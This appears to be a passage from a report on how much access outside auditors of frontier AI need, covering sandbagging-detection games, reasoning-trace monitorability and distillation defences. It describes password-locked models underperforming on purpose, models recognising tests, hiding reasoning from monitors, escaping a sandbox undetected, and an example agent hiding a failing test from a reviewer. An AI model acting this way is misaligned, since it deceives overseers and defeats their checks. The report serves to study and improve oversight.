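The auditor needs about $3/\varepsilon$ prompts to get this chance down to 5 per cent, a rule that follows from a result in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts takes about 30,000 prompts to catch, and one that occurs once in a million takes about three million. If the model answers 100 million prompts a day, its users will see the rarer behaviour about 100 times daily.

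Auditors look for prompts that cause trouble rather than choosing them at random, but Srivastava shows that this need not help. If the prompts that set off the behaviour could lie anywhere, an auditor who picks each prompt based on earlier replies still has at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of hitting one. Conditions that are rare in testing may also be common in use, as when a driver in a snowy region buys a self-driving car whose makers rarely tested it in snow.

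These results describe the worst case, in which the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other prompt. Real faults usually show some signs, and skilled testers find many that random testing would miss. However, a model that can recognise a test comes close to the worst case, because it can behave well on every prompt that looks like a test.

The company also chooses which version of the model the auditor tests, for how long, and with which filters between the model and the user. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only replies can't examine the filters separately, so a refusal may come from the model or from a classifier that someone will eventually get around. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the replies to them without fixing the underlying fault. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,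 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that developers who publish only the results obtained with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone disabled them.

When a company hides its model's reasoning traces, outside auditors can't examine them, whether the company wants to stop distillers or conceal a problem, and they can't tell which motive it has.

### A model that fails on purpose

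Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one is able to. Companies decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbags could go on sale with too few. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Researchers who want to practise detecting sandbagging have therefore had to build models that do it.

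Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest between two teams drawn from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a blue team playing the auditors had to identify the sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Cedar, was originally a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The red team distilled a much weaker Llama model into it, so that Cedar imitates the weaker model unless the prompt begins with a password. One question asks how many musical instruments are in a list that includes five trombones. Cedar gives the correct answer, eleven, with the password, but answers eight without it. The weaker model answers six.

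To an auditor who sees only the replies, Cedar's mistakes look like those of a mediocre model. Trying more prompts doesn't help, because nobody would guess the password, a string of special tokens that never appears in ordinary text. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, mostly reading transcripts and trying prompts, and concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

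If a model reasons its way to failing a test, its reasoning trace may reveal the plan, along with any suspicion that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues say that traces help evaluators distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit on ability. They mention that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception because it recognised the tests. A summary of the trace might mention such a suspicion, but if it doesn't, an auditor can't tell whether the trace did. Traces probably wouldn't have helped with Cedar, because the red team trained the underperformance directly into its weights, so the model doesn't need to reason about it.

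Logprobs are most useful for behaviour that is too rare to sample. Imagine an auditor who wants to know how likely an agent is to write a particular five-token command that deletes a security log. The probability of the whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0008$$

The auditor can get this figure, about one in 1,200, by running the text through the model once, whereas sampling would take some 3,700 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the command at all. Scoring one command does not cover the other wordings an agent could use to delete a log. A reasoning model's probabilities also depend on the trace it has just written, so the auditor has to average over many traces. The auditor needs an interface that scores text they supply, since a list of the 20 most likely tokens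 may leave out one that is in the command.

On a multiple-choice test, logprobs could show that a model repeatedly prefers the wrong answer by a narrow margin, which would look suspicious. Cedar would probably have passed this check too, because the red team had trained it to match the weaker model's probabilities as well as its words.

Activations gave the blue team its best clue in the first phase. The team used a probe, a simple classifier that turns the activations $h$ at one layer into a score:

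$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

To find $w$ and $b$, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations, and fitted the values that best separated the two cases. It then ran the probe while the models took their tests. Cedar had high deception scores on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probe also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the red team had trained into other models, and the blue team did not trust the probe enough to act on its results.

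Activations can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which replies seldom can. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If the auditor finds no classifier that can tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be using that information. This evidence covers prompts the auditor never tried, though it isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

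Fine-tuning exposed Cedar. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores jumped on test after test. A weak model could hardly have learned so much from one example, so the ability must have been there already. The team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. Fine-tuning is worth doing even when nobody suspects sandbagging, because it shows the worst a model could do if somebody stole it and removed its safeguards.

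Documents help auditors interpret these results. Taylor and colleagues say that a developer can cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a superficial attempt to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. An auditor who knows that the company tried this knows where to look. Internal test results or a copy saved earlier in training would show whether the model once did better. The game's rules stopped the blue team from comparing Cedar with the model it came from because this would have been too easy. In practice, auditors have had to accept less. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

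Documents can reveal causes as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that in about 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

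### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels. At Access Level 1, outside evaluators can query the model before release, read its raw traces, switch off the classifiers, and test a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. They receive the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and an outline of the training data, and have at least 20 working days. Level 2 adds logprobs, fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, and a detailed description of the company's internal tests. Level 3 adds activations, gradients, the full internal test reports, and a breakdown of the training data.

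These levels ask for more than evaluators have often had. Apollo and AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider Level 2 clearly within reach for the leading companies, and Level 2 would have been enough to catch Cedar. (They class this kind of fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box.)

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, examines how much confidence an audit can justify, and it covers the whole company as well as the model. Each of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), listed in the rows below, adds to the one before.

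| Level | What the company hands over | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Query access to several versions, with the filters on or off; reasoning traces; the scores behind the logprobs; some documents and written assurances | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; some training data; records of incidents and of computing use; staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
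| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; the training data; continuous access to internal messages about safety and security | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; hardware for testing; sites and staff at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

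Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 matched the best existing practice, expected AAL-2 to become feasible within months, and said AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need new technology. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-1 audit could easily pass a model that sandbags, because auditors only start using the model's internals to investigate sandbagging at AAL-2.

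Both schemes include raw reasoning traces at the lowest level. The public interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return summaries at most, so they provide less than either group considers the minimum for an audit.

### Are traces good evidence?

A model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Casper and colleagues made the related point in 2024 that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. Newer models give more cause for doubt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers anticipated.

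A Chinese news article on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up in traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

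A clean reasoning trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong with a model, and it is getting weaker. But a trace in which the model plans to fail a test is still strong evidence that something is wrong, and auditors can't find one unless they are allowed to read the traces. Models also can't yet do everything without writing out their reasoning. They may manage a problem that would take a student forty minutes, but agents now take on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they still write down their reasoning for those.

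*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises what AISI learned from interviews with 25 experts. It calls reasoning text the most informative signal currently available for monitoring, and among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act. Watching only a model's actions is a useful minimum but isn't enough. 凤凰网科技 describes a later AISI experiment that supports this, in which models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated, restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions without reading their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about a sixth of all runs. The experiment doesn't show how many more escapes the monitor would have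 caught if it had read the reasoning.

Monitoring reasoning traces was one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding them, so it can hardly call them worthless as evidence. If traces become uninformative, auditors will have to depend more on activations, which they are not ready to do. Taylor reports that simple probes have begun to appear in production systems, but that white-box methods in general can't yet make up for what auditors would lose. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model as of January 2026. This lack of experience is a good argument for letting auditors practise on such models now, but it doesn't support telling the public that a white-box audit would settle whether a model is safe.

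### Cost, error and repeatability

An audit at AAL-2 would cost about one per cent of a $100 million training run, so cost alone is a weak objection for the largest companies. Staff time may be scarcer than money. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to set up the safeguards and supervise the evaluators, that few companies have people with experience of this, and that a longer audit may delay a release.

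Deeper access can also mislead auditors. With permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly, up from one. It caught Cedar and cleared a harmless model, but it stopped suspecting Oak, the second sandbagger. Oak underperforms only on hacking puzzles, and the team ran out of time to train it on any. Training on one example also raised the scores of some harmless models by ten percentage points, which made them look like sandbaggers.

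Still, most of the team's false alarms came from reading transcripts and trying prompts. It was 95 per cent confident that a model called Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the harmless model the team was using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models can't show how often auditors err, but the game does show that access is much less useful than it sounds when auditors don't have enough time and practice. Other experiments have measured the benefit of access more directly.

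Cen and Alur make the best case for black-box tests. The results are about the system people will use, unlike evidence from training data or code, since the same data and code can produce models that behave differently. An auditor can run the same test on many companies' models, and again after each update, without knowing much about their design. Other people can also repeat the test to check the result, at least while the model remains available. If a finding rests on traces the company won't let anyone publish, readers have to take the auditor's word for it.

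Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum auditors should get, but they accept that it isn't always enough. It can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer follows good practice, and they suggest adding logprobs in some cases. They object mainly to opening the entire training process, which they think is often unnecessary. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Even if Google was right about source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves, that is not a reason to deny auditors access to traces, logprobs or activations.

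The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Black-box tests are a good way to show that a model does something, and other people can check the results. The problem arises when a company or regulator treats a lack of bad results as proof that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues therefore want every published audit to state what access the auditors had, which would not require companies to reveal any secrets.

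### Researchers and customers without an agreement

People with an ordinary account also have reason to want more access, because they test the model with all its filters on and see at most a summary of its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues note that the safeguards on a public model can hide what it is capable of, and that limits on the number of requests may prevent statistically sound results. If a researcher sees the model fail a hacking exercise, it may lack the skill, a filter may have interfered, or the model may be sandbagging. The summary may not be enough to tell which.

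Independent researchers matter because, unlike contracted evaluators, they decide what to study and when to publish without a company's control. They have also found things that mattered to the companies, including the leak of architectural details through logprobs in 2024 and a flaw in the protection of OpenAI's encrypted reasoning in 2026. They can study models with downloadable weights as deeply as they like, as the blue team did, but what they learn may not hold for the most capable models, which are closed.

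Customers have a more practical complaint. A business that lets an agent change its files or spend its money is responsible for the consequences. If the agent makes a mistake, the business has a log of actions and perhaps a summary, but it can't give the raw trace to an expert of its choice. It also can't verify how many hidden tokens the AI company is charging it for.

The conflict with the companies is harder to resolve here than for auditors under contract, because a company that sends raw traces to every customer also sends them to distillers. It is easier to defend a request for a limited number of traces for researchers whose identity the company has checked. Customers can already keep their agents' reasoning in encrypted form, so a company could also agree to decrypt a particular record after an accident. Either way, the company would still choose whom to trust, and researchers would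 still need legal protection if they published something it disliked.

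## Whether hiding reasoning stops copying

Hiding reasoning traces protects a company if distillers can't get the traces some other way and a student model learns much less from the answers and summaries that customers still see. If hiding traces barely slows copying, the burden on auditors is hard to justify. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in late 2026 suggesting that extracting traces has become much harder and that a student model learns more from exact traces than from summaries. Two academic papers from the same year found that distillers can build useful traces from the summaries, so the exact text may matter less than the companies' figures suggest.

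### How often extraction succeeds

OpenAI says the distillers in the operation it made public in September 2026 got the model to repeat its hidden reasoning, without breaking the encryption. The company now trains its models to recognise and refuse such requests, using past successful attacks as examples. Classifiers check incoming requests and outgoing text, including text sent to outside tools, which could otherwise reveal the reasoning. If someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, the interface discards the reasoning that came after it.

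A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the results of OpenAI's internal test of these defences. Six AI models acted as attackers. They had access only to what an outside customer would see, and they changed tactics based on the replies.

| What the attacker wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, with its September defences | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, with its November defences |
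|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is large, but the two columns differ in the model as well as the defences, so OpenAI can't credit all of it to the defences. OpenAI also used its own attackers, and a rival laboratory with skilled staff and months to spare might do better. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI gives no figure for how often the defences block legitimate requests. The test counts only extraction of the protected reasoning, so it misses a distiller who reads a summary and works out something similar.

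Even a low success rate can yield many reasoning traces if a distiller makes enough attempts. If each of the 16,000 suspicious prompts that OpenAI counted over two days in July had been a separate attempt to extract the reasoning behind an earlier question, a success rate of 54 per cent would have yielded about 8,600 traces, and 0.2 per cent about 32. At the lower rate, a million attempts would yield about 2,000. OpenAI therefore also looks for groups of accounts acting together, and it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

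In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates, from what it calls early evidence, that new methods have cut the data real distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying more precisely that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

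That estimate is more relevant than a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers found a method it can't detect, the estimate would overstate the reduction. The estimate also covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞, whereas the proxy networks that Anthropic described in February also sent requests through other companies' clouds. The web description of Anthropic's October post claims a cut of more than 90 per cent in "the rate of distillation". That goes further than the evidence, because a distiller who gives up on raw traces and trains on summaries is still distilling.

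Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about the drawbacks of its defences. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the same announcement, says that the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. On a million legitimate requests that could still mean up to 1,000 refusals, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic also says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens. It wants other developers to do the same, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker protection. A fall in what distillers collect from Claude therefore doesn't show that they are collecting less overall.

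### What the exact text adds

OpenAI trained two copies of one model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on summaries. Comparing these students gives a rough idea of how much the exact text adds. The teacher was in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI tested the students before and after a light round of reinforcement learning.

日本時事新聞 gives the scores on two security tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

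| Test | Stage | Summaries | Exact traces | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

Exact traces helped on both tests, and the advantage remained after reinforcement learning, which widened the gap on ExploitBench and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro. But reinforcement learning made more difference than the choice of training text. It raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent on SEC-bench Pro, well above the 13.3 per cent that the other student reached from exact traces alone. A rival without the traces could more than make up for their absence with reinforcement learning, which it would probably use anyway, although a rival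 with both would still be ahead.

These scores come from the most generous setting, which let the students use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning (OpenAI's count gives some tokens more weight than others). With only about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning was reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0 per cent and the student trained on exact traces 13.6. One likely explanation is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, which hurts its score when it has to stop early. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copy acquires. That is reasonable for the hardest tasks, where models think longest and a copy could do the most harm.

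Anthropic found a similar difference in ordinary programming. 许 reports that a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8 per cent. The gap of 8.6 points is close to OpenAI's. But 71.8 per cent is a high score for a student that never saw the exact reasoning. 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much of its ability came from the summaries.

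Both companies compared exact traces with unmodified summaries. A distiller can instead expand the summaries back into longer text before training on them.

### Rebuilding traces from summaries

Zhang and colleagues used the public traces of an openly available reasoning model to train a model that writes a full reasoning trace when given a question, the answer and a summary. They then applied it to the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained student models on the traces it wrote. These traces need only be a sensible route from the question to the answer, even if they differ from GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning.

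To test how closely the invented traces match real ones, Zhang and colleagues ran the method on DeepSeek-R1, which doesn't hide its reasoning. A trace-writing model that had learned from a much weaker model than R1 produced traces about 81 per cent as long as R1's, and they scored 53 out of 100 for overlap in the tokens used. An untrained model asked to expand the summaries scored 35. The trained model still scored 49 when given only the question and answer. Hiding the summaries as well as the reasoning would therefore leave distillers with a good deal to work from.

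Students learned much more from the invented traces than from the raw material:

| Student | Test | Trained on invented traces | Trained on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500, competition maths | 52.4% | 16.4%, on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JEEBench, physics, chemistry and maths | 31.6% | 19.7%, on traces from the weak open model |

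The 36-point difference on MATH500 probably overstates how much the student learned from the invented traces. Training on short texts can damage a student, as it did when Qwen's score fell after training on R1's answers alone, so some of the 36 points may reflect damage that the invented traces avoided rather than ability they added. The JEEBench result is better evidence. Training on traces from the weak open model, which had taught the trace-writing model how to write out its reasoning, gave a much lower score, so most of the extra ability must have come from what GPT-5.4 mini's interface returned and not from the weak model.

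The invented traces sometimes worked better than the true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because real traces contain wrong turns, while the invented ones go straight to the answer.

Javaheri and colleagues used a simpler method and added reinforcement learning after distillation. They object that earlier studies of defences test the student straight after distillation, although a serious rival would follow it with reinforcement learning. In their comparison on the same maths questions, reinforcement learning alone almost always beat distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

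The explanation lies in the problems a model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time looks useless on a normal test, but it has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can improve such a model because there are some successes to strengthen. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly increases the number of problems the student can solve in many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then makes those successes more reliable. An approximate reasoning trace may therefore be good enough if it only has to make success possible.

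They first tested this on open models, where they could compare the results with the true traces. The teacher was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, and the student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Another small Llama model, with no special training for the job, expanded summaries into traces. Straight after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one trained on the originals. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on the two harder maths tests, and both did clearly better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation. Expanded summaries sometimes made the student lose more of its ability on easier problems.

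The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Javaheri and colleagues had obtained full traces from both models through a flaw they reported to the companies, so they could compare the two kinds of training text directly. They also ran the method on Gemini Flash 3.6, but Google had already fixed the flaw, so they had no true traces for comparison.

OpenAI found a lasting advantage for exact traces, but Javaheri and colleagues found none. OpenAI's unexpanded summaries and light reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and students also differed. Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics and only had enough computing power to apply reinforcement learning to students of up to three billion weights, far smaller than anything a rival laboratory would release. Long security tasks may depend on details that a summary omits and a student can't easily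 rediscover by trial and error. Settling the matter would require expanding a leading model's summaries, training a large student on them with plenty of reinforcement learning, and testing it on long programming or security tasks. Only a few companies could afford to do that, including OpenAI, which says it will vary the student and the training procedure in further tests.

Until then, the companies' comparisons show how much better exact traces work than the simplest use of summaries. Their advantage over the methods a capable rival would use is probably smaller, and in mathematics it may be close to zero.

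### How many traces a student needs

The number of traces determines how much a leak would help a rival and how far a company has to reduce extraction. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model went from 8 correct answers to 15 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

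These thousand traces are a tenth of the number that Zhang and colleagues used, but a distiller would have to collect more than a thousand. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered about 59,000 traces and picked the thousand for quality, difficulty and variety. A student trained on a thousand chosen at random did noticeably worse. The student was also a capable model that had already seen a lot of mathematics, so it probably learned to use its knowledge at greater length more than it learned anything new. Copying a leading model's skill at long programming or security tasks would presumably take far more traces. The Frontier Model Forum says that what a student can do depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power is available to train it.

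Even if hiding reasoning cut the number of traces distillers could collect by 99 per cent, they would have enough left to be useful. If every one of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded a trace, 1 per cent would be about 1.5 million. The cut would matter to a company that wanted traces from every field and every new model, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of improvement in mathematics that *s1* achieved with a thousand traces.

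Distillers can also get help from a model without seeing its reasoning. Anthropic reported in February that some used Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. OpenAI's new usage policies, in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its models for such work when building a competing model, but a contract won't stop anyone who opens accounts under false names.

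Hiding traces makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Companies have good reason to keep raw traces from anonymous accounts, because distillers operate on such a scale that even a modest obstacle is worth having. The case for withholding a few hundred traces from an auditor is already weak, and it is weaker if a rival can build usable substitutes from summaries. Several thousand complete traces on hard problems would be a more serious loss, so a company could fairly ask an auditor to read those on the company's computers.

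The more promising defences also interfere less with audits. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a company can stop distillation by changing each reply, because whatever makes a reply useful to an honest user also makes it useful to a distiller. They recommend looking for patterns across many requests instead. OpenAI and Anthropic now do some of this. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. This kind of defence depends on who is asking and how much output they collect, so the company can make an exception for an auditor it knows.

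### Altering traces instead of hiding them

Some researchers have proposed that companies show reasoning traces but make them poor training data for other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher model picks each token. The paper presents the method partly as a way to avoid secrecy, since fear of distillation gives companies a reason to shorten traces and hide token probabilities.

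Under antidistillation sampling, the chance of picking token $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $p_T(x)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to $x$ as the next token. Raising the temperature, $\tau$, gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. $\hat\Delta(x)$ estimates how much training on the token would harm a student. The company chooses $\lambda$, the weight it gives to causing that harm, and with $\lambda = 0$ the rule reduces to ordinary sampling. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the tokens add up to one.

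The difficult part is the harm estimate, because the company doesn't know what student the distiller will train. It uses a small stand-in, called the proxy model, with weights $\theta_P$. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on some set of test problems, so that a higher value means a worse model. A small training step on token $x$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)$, and the resulting change in the test loss is proportional to

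$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

This inner product is positive if learning the token makes the proxy worse at the test problems. Calculating it directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every reply. Savani and colleagues avoid this by noticing that the same quantity also describes how fast the token's log-probability rises as the proxy gets worse. With $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, they can therefore use

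$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\varepsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The company makes two copies of the proxy in advance, one slightly worse at the test problems and one slightly better. A token gets a positive score if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does. Running each copy once scores every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between three words, with $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The numbers are invented for illustration.

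| Next word | Teacher's probability | Harm estimate | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | −1 | 38% |
| then | 30% | +1 | 52% |
| but | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The teacher's most likely word would normally be "so", but the rule changes it to "then". The sentence still makes sense because all three words were already plausible. Over thousands of tokens, such small changes make the trace worse as training material.

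In the example Savani and colleagues highlight, the teacher scored 72 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a student distilled from it in the ordinary way scored up to 52. Antidistillation sampling cut the student's score to as low as 40 and reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4 per cent. Raising the temperature instead, until the teacher lost the same amount, left the student at about 52. Antidistillation sampling also worked when the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a company can't know what its rivals will train.

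The protection doesn't seem to survive reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues retested the method with students of half a billion weights and three strengths of alteration, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent relative to its normal level. The students did worse after distillation, as intended. But after reinforcement learning, those trained on traces from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces. Lasting damage appeared only at the strongest setting, which made the teacher too bad for anyone to want to use. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would be too much for a commercial product. They didn't test a setting as mild as the one in the MMLU example, but a milder setting is unlikely to give longer-lasting protection. Their students were again very small, and larger ones might recover more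 or less easily.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same defence can look effective or useless depending on how the attacker uses a budget and which features of the interface are open. In one case, adding a single token neutralised a defence that had removed most of the benefit of distillation under other assumptions. The paper recommends that all research on altered outputs state which attacker it assumes, and that companies repeat the tests whenever their interface changes. The percentages that OpenAI and Anthropic publish would be easier to judge if both companies followed this advice.

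Newer methods let the teacher reason normally and change the trace afterwards. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to do this. One instructs a language model to rewrite the trace so that it is less useful for training, and the other uses gradients to choose the changes. They report that the instruction-based version strongly blocks distillation and even improves the teacher's performance. If this holds up, rewriting hurts ordinary users much less than antidistillation sampling does.

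*Protecting the Trace* criticises earlier methods for depending on heavy fine-tuning or a proxy student, and for often making the teacher much worse. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the company first decides how to alter its traces, knowing that the distiller will then train on them as best it can. The resulting method, TraceGuard, finds the sentences in a finished trace that matter most to the teacher's reasoning and spoils them. It needs no access to the model's internals.

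The objection that Javaheri and colleagues raise applies to both rewriting methods. If a rewritten trace keeps enough information to help a reader, a distiller may be able to expand it into a usable trace, and reinforcement learning can then fill in much of what is missing. Before a company could rely on rewriting, tests would have to show that it prevents this.

### Altered traces as audit evidence

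Altering reasoning traces would make them more visible to the public, but it could make them worse evidence for auditors, who read them to find out why a model did something. Researchers who design ways to alter traces check that the answers stay correct, the text stays coherent and student models learn less from it. A trace can meet all three conditions and still lack the sentence that explains the model's action.

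TraceGuard is the most worrying in this respect because it spoils the sentences that matter most to the model's reasoning, which are also the ones an auditor most wants to read. An agent might write, "The reviewer only opens the summary file, so I can leave the failing test out." If that sentence determined what the agent did next, TraceGuard would be likely to spoil it. The auditor might then see a vague remark about tidying up the results and conclude that the agent had been careless. Conversely, a false step inserted to mislead student models could look like an attempt to mislead the user. These dangers follow from how the method works, but only an experiment with auditors could show how often they would arise.

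A summary has a similar weakness, but its reader at least knows that something is missing. An altered trace looks complete.

The remedy depends on when the alteration happens. If the company rewrites a finished trace, it can store the original, which led to the answer, and give it to auditors while the public gets the altered version. With antidistillation sampling there is no original. The model generates each token from the altered ones before it, so the altered trace is the text that led to the answer. If that trace contains a plan to cheat, the auditor should take the plan seriously. But the auditor can't assume that the model would write the same things, or write them as often, with the alteration switched off. A company that used the method would need to let auditors test the model with and without the alteration, particularly if its own staff use the unaltered version.

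Auditors would also need to know that a company alters its reasoning traces. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. It didn't say whether this meant altering the text. A researcher with an ordinary account can't check, so they can't tell whether an odd step in a model's visible reasoning came from the model or from the defence.

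## How much audits lose when access is restricted

Deeper access is worth the risk of exposure only if it changes what auditors find. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested this by giving auditors the same task with different amounts of access. Seeing inside the model helped auditors a great deal on some tasks, hardly at all on others, and occasionally misled them. These experiments mostly compare access to a model's answers with access to its logprobs, activations and weights. They provide little evidence about raw reasoning traces, which are now the most disputed material.

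### Exchange rates between access, data and computing power

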